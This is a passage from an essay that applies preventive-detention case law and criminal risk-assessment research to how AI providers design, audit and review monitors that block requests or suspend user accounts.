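A standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be, not how dangerous the person must be. A judge could be almost certain that someone has a 5% chance of attacking a neighbour, or could half believe a witness who says an attack is planned for tonight. A provider that sets a threshold of 0.8 needs to know whether its score measures certainty or dangerousness.

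#### How long the state may hold someone

In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that the way a state confines someone, and for how long, must have "some reasonable relation" to its reason for confining them. Indiana had charged Theon Jackson, a deaf man with an intellectual disability who could barely communicate, and committed him until he was fit to stand trial, which doctors doubted he ever would be. He had been confined for three and a half years by the time the Court ruled. The Court said Indiana could hold him only for as long as it reasonably needed to find out whether he was likely to become fit. If he was not, the state had to start ordinary commitment proceedings or release him.

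The US Supreme Court declined to set a limit in weeks or months. Shortly afterwards, in *McNeil v. Patuxent Institution* (1972), it considered the case of Edward McNeil, a prisoner with a five-year sentence whom Maryland had kept in an institution for six years "for observation". Maryland argued that observation did not require a full hearing. The Court replied that this argument might have had some force if the observation had been brief. Lesser safeguards may be appropriate for a short confinement, but then its length "must be strictly limited".

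Of the commitment cases, *McNeil* involves the problem that providers are most likely to face. A provider can reasonably impose a suspension "pending review" quickly and on thin evidence because it is meant to be temporary. If the review never happens, the suspension becomes a permanent ban, imposed through procedures that were adequate only for a temporary one.

#### Why dangerousness alone is not enough

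Terry Foucha broke into a house with a revolver during what was probably a drug-induced psychosis. A Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later, the psychosis was gone. Doctors found no mental illness, only an antisocial personality, which they did not regard as a disease. But Foucha had been in several fights at the hospital, and one doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, so he remained in the hospital.

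In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the state could hold Foucha only while he was both ill and dangerous, and he was no longer ill. The Court contrasted Louisiana's scheme with the one in *Salerno*, where detention was short and the government had to prove its case. In Louisiana the state "need prove nothing", and no witness had positively testified that Foucha would be dangerous. The majority also feared that Louisiana could use the same argument to keep many convicts locked up after their sentences ended, since many have a personality like Foucha's.

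Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote and wrote separately to limit the ruling. She thought a state might be able to detain someone like Foucha under a narrower law, if the kind and length of detention fit a pressing danger. But she would not let a state confine a sane person as a mental patient without some medical justification.

A doctor's refusal to certify that a patient is safe is not a finding that the patient is dangerous. Similarly, a banned user may be unable to prove that they meant no harm even if they meant none. A provider that restores accounts only when users prove their innocence has adopted Louisiana's rule. Under that rule, a thriller writer can send in a manuscript, but a user who was merely angry has no evidence to offer.

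Five years after *Foucha*, in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to confine a dangerous man who had already served his sentence. The vote was again five to four. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children repeatedly since 1955. He testified that under stress he could not "control the urge", and that the only sure way to stop him was "to die". As his release approached, Kansas committed him under a new law on sexually violent predators. The Court repeated that dangerousness alone is "ordinarily not a sufficient ground" for committing someone indefinitely. Kansas had satisfied this rule by also proving that Hendricks had a mental abnormality, paedophilia, that made it hard for him to control himself.

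The Kansas law required a jury to find beyond a reasonable doubt that Hendricks met its definition, a higher standard than *Addington* required. Each order lasted at most a year, after which the state had to prove its case again to the same standard. The Court took the yearly renewal as evidence that Kansas meant to confine people only while their condition made them dangerous, and therefore that the commitment was not punishment.

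Kansas then argued that it did not need to prove any lack of control. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that the state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", though not a total lack of control. The difficulty must be enough to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist", and a diagnosis alone may not show that. The Court cited research finding that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, so a state that relied on that diagnosis alone could commit about half of its male prisoners.

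Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that self-control is the wrong thing to test. A man with "a will of steel" who believes that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is still plainly dangerous. Scalia is right that self-control is a poor guide to danger, but the requirement makes more sense as a way to divide cases between civil and criminal law. People who can control themselves can respond to the threat of punishment, so the state should normally wait for them to offend and then prosecute.

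Most users whom a monitor flags can control themselves, so the commitment cases offer no precedent for restraining them indefinitely because they seem dangerous. A provider can still require more than a risk score before restraining a user. The natural choice is conduct, such as stating an intention to do harm or taking a step towards carrying it out.

### The European alternative

German courts can order preventive detention for dangerous offenders who have finished their sentences and do not have a mental illness that would send them to a hospital. One offender, M., whose full name the court withheld, had at least seven convictions and had spent only a few weeks of his adult life outside prison. In 1986 a court convicted him of attempted murder and robbery, sentenced him to five years and ordered preventive detention afterwards. At the time, the law capped a first period of such detention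 at ten years.

In 1998 Germany removed the cap, including for people already in detention. M. had been due for release in September 2001, but the courts kept him in detention. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld this in 2004 for reasons much like those in *Salerno*. It held that preventive detention protected the public and did not express blame, so the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment did not apply. But the court required stronger justification the longer detention lasted. After ten years, release was supposed to be the rule, and continued detention required a report from an outside psychiatrist.

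In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5 lists the only grounds on which a state may take away someone's liberty. One is conviction, but M.'s conviction no longer justified his detention after ten years, because the court that convicted him could not have ordered a longer detention. Another is preventing an offence, but the offences Germany feared were not specific enough as to time, place or victim. Article 7 forbids imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the person committed the crime. M. lived in a separate prison building, wore his own clothes and had a more comfortable cell, but the European Court still considered his detention a penalty.

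In *Salerno* the American court asked whether the government's interest outweighed the defendant's liberty, whereas the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the detention fitted a ground on a closed list. The list is less restrictive than it first appears, because one ground allows states to detain people "of unsound mind". The European court relied on that ground in a later preventive detention case, *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), and found no violation of either article.

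For providers, the useful part of *M.* is its treatment of changed rules. If a provider suspends a user for 30 days and then introduces permanent bans for the same conduct, it should not extend the suspension just because its policy has become stricter. It can still act on new messages.

### Does balancing protect enough?

In *Rethinking Preventive Detention*, the legal scholar Ahilan Arulanantham challenges the basis of the American approach. He argues that weighing safety against liberty is a modern invention. Before the Second World War, the state could not detain people preventively to stop conduct that the criminal law could punish. If officials feared a robbery, they had to use the law against robbery, with all the protections of a criminal trial. This rule began to erode with the mass incarceration of Japanese Americans during the war. It disappeared as the Supreme Court approved the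 detention of non-citizen Communists and then of defendants awaiting trial. In Arulanantham's view, the balancing test that replaced it has proved flexible enough to justify nearly every detention scheme governments have created.

If a court weighs the public's safety against one person's liberty afresh in each case, the state can nearly always win by describing a large enough danger. Everyone has a stake in public safety, and the person who would lose their liberty is often unsympathetic.

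Klein and Wittes (2011) had already published an opposing history, *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, when Arulanantham wrote. They call the supposed American aversion to preventive detention a "civic myth" and list powers to hold enemy soldiers, people with contagious diseases, the dangerously mentally ill, immigrants facing deportation and witnesses who might disappear. Many of these powers are older than the Bill of Rights, and some were once broader than they are now. On their account, American law tolerates only as much preventive detention as legislatures and courts think necessary to prevent grave harm.

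The two histories conflict less than they seem to, because a rule against using detention to bypass the criminal law would not affect quarantine or prisoner-of-war camps. Having smallpox is not a crime, and neither is being an enemy soldier. The histories do disagree about people such as Salerno, who the state fears will commit ordinary crimes. The length of Klein and Wittes's list proves little about whether the state may detain such people.

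A better reply to Arulanantham is that the law has not relied on balancing alone. Foucha won because Louisiana had failed to prove a required element, and *Crane* required states to prove a lack of control, however dangerous the offender. Klein and Wittes find the same pattern across many detention laws, in which the state must usually prove some fact besides danger and someone must keep checking whether the detention is still justified. These fixed requirements are harder to argue away than a balance. The older rule also has a drawback, because criminal law can reach an attempt or a conspiracy but may come too late to stop someone who is about to kill and has told nobody.

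A provider cannot adopt the older rule, because it has no criminal courts to send a user to. But Arulanantham's suspicion of balancing applies even more strongly to providers. A judge who balances safety against liberty has no stake in the result, but a provider does, because it will probably suffer much more publicly for missing an attacker than for wrongly suspending a thousand customers. It should therefore commit to fixed conditions in advance, and it should not cite "safety" to skip protections that it gives to users accused of breaking its rules.

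### Taking away the gun

Jail and hospital are poor comparisons for a suspended account, which leaves the user at home and free to go anywhere. A closer one is the extreme risk protection order, usually known as a red flag order. It temporarily bars a dangerous person from having guns but otherwise leaves them at liberty. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and more than 20 American states now have one. The details vary, but the usual sequence is this:

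1. A police officer, or in many states a relative, asks a civil court for an emergency order. The judge can grant it the same day without hearing from the gun owner, often on a fairly low standard of proof.
2. The court holds a full hearing soon afterwards, typically within two or three weeks. The owner can contest the evidence, and the person seeking the order has to prove the danger, in many states by clear and convincing evidence.
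3. A final order usually lasts up to a year. In many states the owner can ask the court to end it early, and it expires unless someone proves the danger again.

The process requires neither a criminal charge nor, in general, a psychiatric diagnosis. The court looks at the danger directly, which makes the process less vulnerable to Stevens's objection in *Salerno*. But it also omits the proof of something beyond dangerousness that *Foucha* and *Crane* required. This omission seems acceptable for a restraint that is much lighter than confinement and has a fixed end.

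Most of the evidence on whether these orders work concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues, in *Implementation and Effectiveness of Connecticut's Risk-Based Gun Removal Law* (2017), studied 762 people whose guns the police had removed. They counted the later suicides by method and used each method's known fatality rate to estimate the number of attempts. They then estimated how many more people would have died if they had still had their guns, and concluded that Connecticut averted one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. Swanson and colleagues later put the figure at about 10 in Indiana, and at about 17 in a 2024 study of four states.

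These figures estimate deaths that did not happen, so they depend on assumptions, most importantly about how many of the attempts would have involved a gun. That assumption is the main reason the Connecticut estimate is a range. The figures also do not measure precision. If 17 orders avert one suicide, the other 16 people were not necessarily safe, since some may have attempted suicide by another method and survived, or died despite the order.

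Even so, one in 17, or about 6%, is an impressive result for a temporary loss of guns. It is far below the 34% risk at which the benefit of jailing defendants equaled the harm in Mayson's example, but losing a gun for a year is much less harmful than losing one's freedom, and a suicide is a greater harm than an assault.

There is less evidence about violence against others. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (2019), Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which someone had threatened or seemed likely to commit a mass shooting. They found no sign that any of these people had gone on to commit one. This is encouraging, but mass shootings are so rare that perhaps none of them would have done so even without an order.

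Removing guns prevents suicides largely because most people who attempt suicide with a gun die, while most who use other common methods survive. Suspending an account doesn't have this advantage, because a banned user can often find an equally good answer elsewhere. Red flag orders are still a good model of procedure for providers, but the suicide figures are little help in estimating how much harm a suspension would prevent.

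### The recurring conditions

The same conditions recur across these laws, although few of the laws contain all of them in full. The table shows how well each condition carries over to AI services.

| Condition | Example in law | Blocked request | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined class of grave harm | *Salerno*: listed serious offences | Yes, in a published rule | Yes |
| Individual evidence | *Foucha*: positive proof about this person | Evidence about the request is enough | Yes, from the user's own conduct |
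| A raised standard of proof | *Addington*: clear and convincing evidence | No | Rising with the length of the suspension |
| A neutral decision-maker | Judges in red flag hearings | Not for each block | A reviewer who did not make the first decision |
| A time limit | *Jackson*: duration tied to purpose | Largely automatic | Yes, with an expiry date |
| Periodic review | *Hendricks*: fresh proof every year | Review the rule, not each block | Yes, for long suspensions |

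*Salerno* also required proof that no milder measure would work. Providers can easily adopt this condition because they have many milder options, such as refusing to answer a single request.

A blocked request does not need most of the formal procedure. The user loses one answer and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and the block ends as soon as the conversation moves on. American courts already adjust the required procedure to what is at stake, under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Checking every block would also take a lot of labor. If a provider blocks a million requests a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the checks would take nearly 16,700 hours a day, or more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. The provider can instead define the harm narrowly, tell the user that it has blocked the request, and regularly check a random sample of blocks to see whether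 the rule is working.

Suspensions are different because they are fewer and harm each user more. If the same provider suspends 500 accounts a day and spends half an hour reviewing each, it needs about 30 reviewers, which a large company can afford. It could follow the red flag sequence almost exactly. The monitor would suspend the account at once if the danger looks imminent, a person would review the case within days, and the suspension would end on a fixed date unless the provider found new evidence or showed that the old evidence still indicated danger. The provider should carry the burden of proof throughout. If it cannot complete the review in time, it should restore the account, perhaps with more cautious answers on the subject that caused the flag.

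Neutrality is the hardest condition to satisfy. Even a careful second reviewer works for the company that made the first decision and will take the blame if a dangerous user is missed. A private appeal body could reduce the problem, but for most suspensions a different reviewer inside the company is probably the best anyone can expect.

These legal conditions protect people one at a time, which works when each restraint is serious enough for someone to fight it. They protect less well against many small restraints, and this gap matters more for providers than for courts. If a provider wrongly blocks a million harmless requests and each block wastes two minutes, users lose more than 33,000 hours in total, but no single user loses enough to bother appealing. The provider will learn of this harm only if it measures wrongful blocks across the whole service.

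## How well tools predict who will do harm

The Supreme Court gave no figure in *Salerno* for how often predictions of crime come true, but researchers have measured this many times by following people scored by risk assessment tools to see who offended. Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use these tools, which are mostly checklists that turn facts such as age and past convictions into a score. AI providers have published very little similar research on their monitors, so the criminal justice studies are the best available evidence of how well risk scores predict harm.

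### How accurate the tools are

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. It examined nine widely used tools and excluded studies in which designers had calibrated a tool, because those tend to overstate the tool's accuracy. For the tools that predict violence, it counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged.

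The tools flagged 92% of the people who later became violent and 64% of those who did not. The table applies those rates to 1,000 people, assuming that 32% become violent, which was the median base rate in the violence studies.

| | Flagged | Low risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Later violent | 294 | 26 | 320 |
| Not violent | 435 | 245 | 680 |

The tools flag nearly all the people who become violent because they flag 73% of everyone. In the table, 40% of the people flagged become violent, close to the median of 41% that Fazel and colleagues found across the samples. That is only a little higher than the 32% rate for the whole group. A low rating is more informative, since only about 10% of the people who get one become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools identify low-risk people well but that the evidence does not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing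 or release.

They also calculated that a court would need to detain two flagged people to prevent one from being violent. The follow-up in their samples averaged more than four years, so detaining two people for a month would prevent far less violence.

Researchers often summarize a tool's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The violence tools had a median AUC of 0.72. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing tools but little help in working out how many flags are correct.

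Labels such as "high risk" can also mislead. According to Mayson, defendants in the top bracket of the American federal pretrial tool have a projected 10% chance of being rearrested for any crime before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely used tool in state courts, has a separate flag for violence, but only about 8% of the people who get it are rearrested for a violent crime within six months.

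#### Two facts do as well as a commercial tool

The best-known comparison suggests that a more elaborate tool would not do better. COMPAS is a commercial tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. The study used 1,000 defendants drawn at random from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences, and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years.

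The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, so someone who predicted that none of them would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid then built simple statistical models. One that used the seven facts in the descriptions was right 66.6% of the time, and one that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

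Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using 137 features. The company that sells it, now called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these describe what help a defendant needs and aren't used in the risk score. The correction means that COMPAS predicts risk from fewer inputs than Dressel and Farid described, but it doesn't change how accurate the tool is. If a formula with two inputs matches a commercial product, accuracy is probably limited by how little anyone can learn from a criminal record about what a person will do in the next two years.

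The result about lay people is more fragile. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for participants and 65% for COMPAS. But they suspected that the original design had helped the participants, who learned after every guess whether they had been right. So they collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, gave only some of them feedback, and added three more sets of cases.

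In one of the new sets, participants had to predict rearrest for violence, which happened in only 11% of cases. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants who got feedback managed 83%, and those who got none managed 60%, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was. They simply expected too much violence. (Anyone who predicted no violence at all would also have scored about 89%.)

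Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well people ranked defendants by risk. In a set where 9% returned to prison, participants read a fuller description of each person but got no feedback. The half they thought riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an existing tool and 80% for the researchers' own model.

This ought to worry providers that rely on human review to correct an imprecise monitor's errors. A reviewer who bans an angry user rarely finds out what that user would have done, so reviewers work under the conditions in which Lin and colleagues' participants did worst. Reviewers may also make the common mistake of assuming that people who have recently been violent will offend again. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) points out that most do not, and that good statistics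 can correct this impression. Telling reviewers the base rate isn't enough, judging by the participants who ignored it. It might be enough to regularly mix in old cases with known outcomes and tell reviewers how they did.

### Why the errors fall unequally

A tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still make very different mistakes about them. The news organisation ProPublica found this in 2016 when it obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County through a public records request. Its reporters counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

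| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a higher-risk score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the first two rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. COMPAS's developer, then called Northpointe, pointed to the bottom row. A higher-risk score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race, so a judge had no reason to read the score differently for black and white defendants.

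Both sides had described the same data correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that their two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. In the data it used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested.

An invented example shows why. A tool scores people in two groups of 1,000 as "high" or "low" risk. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, and 20% of people with a low score do. The tool is therefore calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same risk in either group. However, 500 people in Group A will reoffend, compared with only 300 in Group B.

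| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| High score, reoffends | 450 | 150 |
| High score, does not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffends | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, does not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so it must also have more high scores. Since 40% of all high scores are wrong, the group has more false positives among fewer harmless people. A harmless member of Group A is therefore four times as likely to get a high score as a harmless member of Group B, even though the tool doesn't use group membership.

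Suppose the designer adjusts Group B's scores so that the tool's error rates are the same for both groups. The tool must then give high scores to 270 of Group B's 300 reoffenders and to 420 of its 700 members who don't reoffend. This replaces one unfairness with another, because only 39% of Group B's high scores are now correct, compared with 60% of Group A's. A judge who knows this will start giving less weight to Group B's scores.

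Chouldechova expresses the link in one equation:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must also differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for tools with any number of scores. A calibrated tool can have the same average score across groups for harmless members, and also for harmful members, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Their proof covers any method of assigning risk, so replacing the tool with a panel of judges would not avoid the trade-off.

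The base rate in these arguments is a rate of arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group looks more dangerous than it is, and a tool that calibrates well to arrests will repeat the error. Data handling can also distort the base rate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped recent defendants from its two-year data unless they were rearrested. This wrongly kept 998 reoffenders and inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But with the same error rates, the corrected base rate lowers COMPAS's precision from 61% to about 52%.

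AI providers will run into the same conflict. Suppose a monitor looks for people who want help breaking into computers, and criminals make up a larger share of new anonymous accounts than of long-standing business accounts. If the monitor is calibrated, it will wrongly flag a larger share of the honest anonymous users than of the honest business users. The provider could defend that gap as a consequence of the base rates, but it could not defend a monitor that mistakes a dialect for a threat. In that case, flags on people who use the dialect would be correct less often than other flags, and comparing precision between groups would reveal the fault. Providers should therefore measure both precision and error rates for each group, because either figure alone can miss a problem.

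### What happens when officials use the scores

Predictions prevent harm only if they lead people to make better decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The results suggested that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the algorithm, and "crime" here mostly means failing to turn up in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

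Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, hoping to jail fewer people without making the public less safe. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants, and over time they went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose along with the releases.

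Stevenson compared Kentucky before and after the law, when other things may also have changed. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids that problem. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the court saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it made little overall difference to the court's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial and found that the tool's recommendations had not made decisions about cash bail more accurate. Letting the tool or a language model decide alone would have made them less accurate. The language model was much weaker than today's, so its result may be out of date. The finding about the tool's advice is likely to hold for longer, because it concerns the people who receive the advice.

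*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) offers one explanation, based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges were short of time, required by law to impose the mildest adequate conditions, and likely to face public anger if a released defendant did something terrible. They cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that eased those pressures. A reviewer at an AI company could easily do the same, citing a score of 0.91 to support a ban but dismissing a score of 0.35 as unreliable. One precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score.

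Some places report much better results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic assessment in 2017. They caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that tend to accompany them, and New Jersey was overhauling its whole bail system at the time.

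Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should evaluate the whole intervention, not just the prediction. Their examples come from outside the courts. A widely used hospital tool for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff who get that many alerts may stop reading them. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that using data to guide student advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Those students got an adviser who could do something about the problem. A provider whose only response to a worrying conversation is to close the account may be unable to make good use of even an accurate prediction.

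### Restraint hides its own mistakes

When a court jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody can observe the mistake. Suppose a judge jails 40 of 100 defendants and releases the other 60, of whom 12 are arrested again. The court can count those 12 errors from arrest records. Perhaps 30 of the 40 people in jail would also have stayed out of trouble if released, but the court's records look the same whether the true number is 30 or none.

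Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. The "label" is the outcome that a tool learns to predict, and earlier decisions determine which labels exist. The problem makes a restraint look more accurate than it is. It can also corrupt the next tool. A designer who trains that tool on released defendants has data only on people judges already considered safe. Assuming that the jailed defendants were dangerous builds the judges' mistakes into the tool.

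Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues could get around part of the problem only because New York's judges differ in leniency and receive cases more or less at random. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, since they could see those people's outcomes. They let the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, then compared the crime that remained with the crime under the stricter judges.

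If a provider blocks every request that its monitor scores above 0.8, no such request goes through, and the provider learns nothing about what the senders would have done. Suppose it blocks 1,000 requests about growing a virus, 999 of them from honest scientists, and no attacks follow. The provider might report that it stopped 1,000 dangerous requests, and its logs would look the same if all 1,000 senders had been terrorists.

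Missed threats do sometimes come to light, as at Tumbler Ridge. A provider that learns mainly from disasters will keep lowering its threshold for blocking, because each disaster is a reason to block more and no visible event is a reason to block less. Appeals reveal some false positives, but only among users who knew about the decision and thought it worth contesting.

Whether reviewers can check a monitor's accuracy depends on what it tries to detect. They can see whether a blocked image shows child abuse, and they can usually tell whether a blocked message broke a usage policy, because blocking doesn't destroy the evidence in either case. But rereading a message cannot show whether a user who asked about rifles and car parks would have shot anyone. A provider that says 95% of its blocks were "correct" should explain whether it means that 95% of the messages broke a rule or that 95% of the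 senders were dangerous. With enough reviewers, it can measure the first percentage, but the second could be a hundred times lower without anyone knowing.

### How to recover the missing evidence

The cheapest remedy is a random audit of past blocks. If reviewers sample 400 blocked requests and find that 100 broke no rule, then probably between 21% and 29% of all blocked requests broke no rule. The sample has to be random because requests that users complained about are not typical, and the reviewers should not know what the monitor decided. This audit can show whether the monitor applies the rule properly, but not whether the rule stops anyone dangerous.

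To learn how well a tool predicts harm, a provider has to let some flagged requests through. It could randomly exempt one in every hundred flagged requests from blocking and watch what the users do next. Most people would accept this for spam or mild insults, but nobody should accept it for instructions on spreading a virus, because the harm from a single bad outcome would far outweigh the value of the knowledge. Random release therefore works best for minor harms, although a provider could still exempt the borderline cases in a more serious category and block the rest.

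Random checks are much less useful for finding dangerous users that a monitor missed. In the earlier example of a million users, the monitor missed one dangerous user among roughly 990,000 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 10,000 of those accounts would have about a 1% chance of including that user. Reviewers do better to check accounts that scored just below the threshold, or to plant realistic test conversations and count how many the monitor catches, though planted tests cover only the kinds of danger the testers thought of.

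Before launching a new monitor, a provider can run it silently, so that it scores real conversations but triggers nothing. The provider quickly learns how many people the monitor would have stopped, and can observe for a while what those people go on to do. A silent run can also reveal patterns of error, such as blocking many crime novelists. It won't show how well the monitor predicts murder unless the trial is enormous. There is also an ethical limit, because a provider that reads a detailed plan for an attack can hardly ignore it for the sake of the experiment. The provider can keep the old monitor and its reviewers working during the trial, but their interventions will again hide some of the outcomes.

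A court ruling once made it possible to test predictions of harm. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had unlawfully kept a man in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then had to move nearly a thousand patients, all supposedly too dangerous for ordinary hospitals, into ordinary hospitals, and many later went home. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). Over four years, only about one in five assaulted anyone. Without the ruling, the other four-fifths would have stayed in secure hospitals, where people might have taken their lack of violence as proof that the security was working.

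Providers create smaller experiments of this kind all the time, when a monitor fails for an afternoon or a company changes its threshold in one country before another. Even a fixed threshold allows a useful comparison. If the threshold is 0.80, users who score 0.79 differ very little from users who score 0.81, but only the second group is blocked, so the first group's later conduct is a fair estimate of what the second group would have done. The estimate holds only near the threshold and is of little use for users who score 0.99.

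The choice of intervention also affects how much a provider can learn about whether a user was dangerous. A user who gets a warning or a more cautious answer can keep talking, and may reveal a plan to do harm or explain that the questions were for a novel, but a banned user can't do either. Among the severe measures, only referral to the police can still provide this kind of evidence, because the police may find a loaded rifle and a map, or a manuscript. A provider that asks the police what they found and records the answers can learn some of the outcomes it would miss after a ban, though a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the user was harmless.

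### What carries over to AI monitors

An AI monitor's main advantage is that it reads what people are doing now, whereas COMPAS and its rivals rely heavily on facts that a defendant cannot change. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, even after allowing for their criminal records and whether they reoffended. A message that names a victim and a date is much stronger evidence than a person's age, and it bears directly on the intention and the steps towards harm that Ferzan requires. The limit on accuracy that Dressel and Farid found probably applies to a monitor that has only vague signs of grievance, but it need not apply to one with evidence this specific.

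The monitor's evidence is also less reliable in some respects than a record of convictions. A message may be fiction, a joke, a quotation or a lie, and many people planning violence will never mention it to a chatbot.

Of all the findings from these studies, base rates transfer worst to AI monitoring. About a third of the people in Fazel and colleagues' violence studies became violent, a high rate because hospitals and courts had already picked them out as worrying. If a provider applied a tool with the same error rates to a million users, ten of them dangerous, it would flag about 640,000 harmless people to catch nine dangerous ones. For half its flags to be correct, a monitor that catches nine of the ten could wrongly flag only nine harmless users, or about one in 110,000. No tool in the criminal justice literature comes near that false positive rate. A provider can make the task easier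 by having the monitor judge only conversations that already contain a threat.

Users can also adapt to a monitor, which defendants mostly cannot do with a risk score. Someone who learns that a word triggers a block can choose another word, spread the questions over several accounts or go to a different service. Honest users have less reason to do this, and many never realise that they need to. Suppose half the dangerous users learn to evade a monitor within a month. The number of correct flags halves while the number of false positives stays the same, so precision falls by almost half with no change to the software. A study of COMPAS that is several years old can still be reliable if defendants have not changed much. The provider of a monitor has to keep measuring its precision, because tests run before launch cover only users who had not yet encountered it.

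## Weighing wrongful blocks against missed harms

Every monitor makes some mistakes, so a provider has to decide whether it would rather block people wrongly or miss harms. The English jurist William Blackstone addressed a similar choice in criminal law in the 1760s, when he wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Nobody calculated that ratio, but criminal law still reflects the preference by requiring prosecutors to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

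There are good reasons to think that prevention reverses this preference. When a court acquits a guilty burglar, the burglary is over and a conviction would not undo it. A missed threat, as Ferzan noted, allows a harm that someone could have stopped, and the victim is as innocent as the people Blackstone wanted to protect. A wrongful block also usually does less harm than a wrongful conviction. In Blackstone's day, someone wrongly convicted of burglary could hang, whereas a virologist loses one answer when a monitor wrongly blocks a question.

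But the reversal depends on the case. Criminal courts accept the risk that an acquitted burglar will break into another house. A preventive measure can also be as harsh as a sentence, as the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody showed. A provider therefore has to compare how bad and how likely each mistake is, rather than simply reverse Blackstone's ratio.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C the damage done by a wrongful intervention, and L the loss from a missed harm. Assume for now that intervening always prevents the harm and that stopping a dangerous person does no damage.

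| | Harmful case (probability p) | Harmless case (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervene | 0 | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

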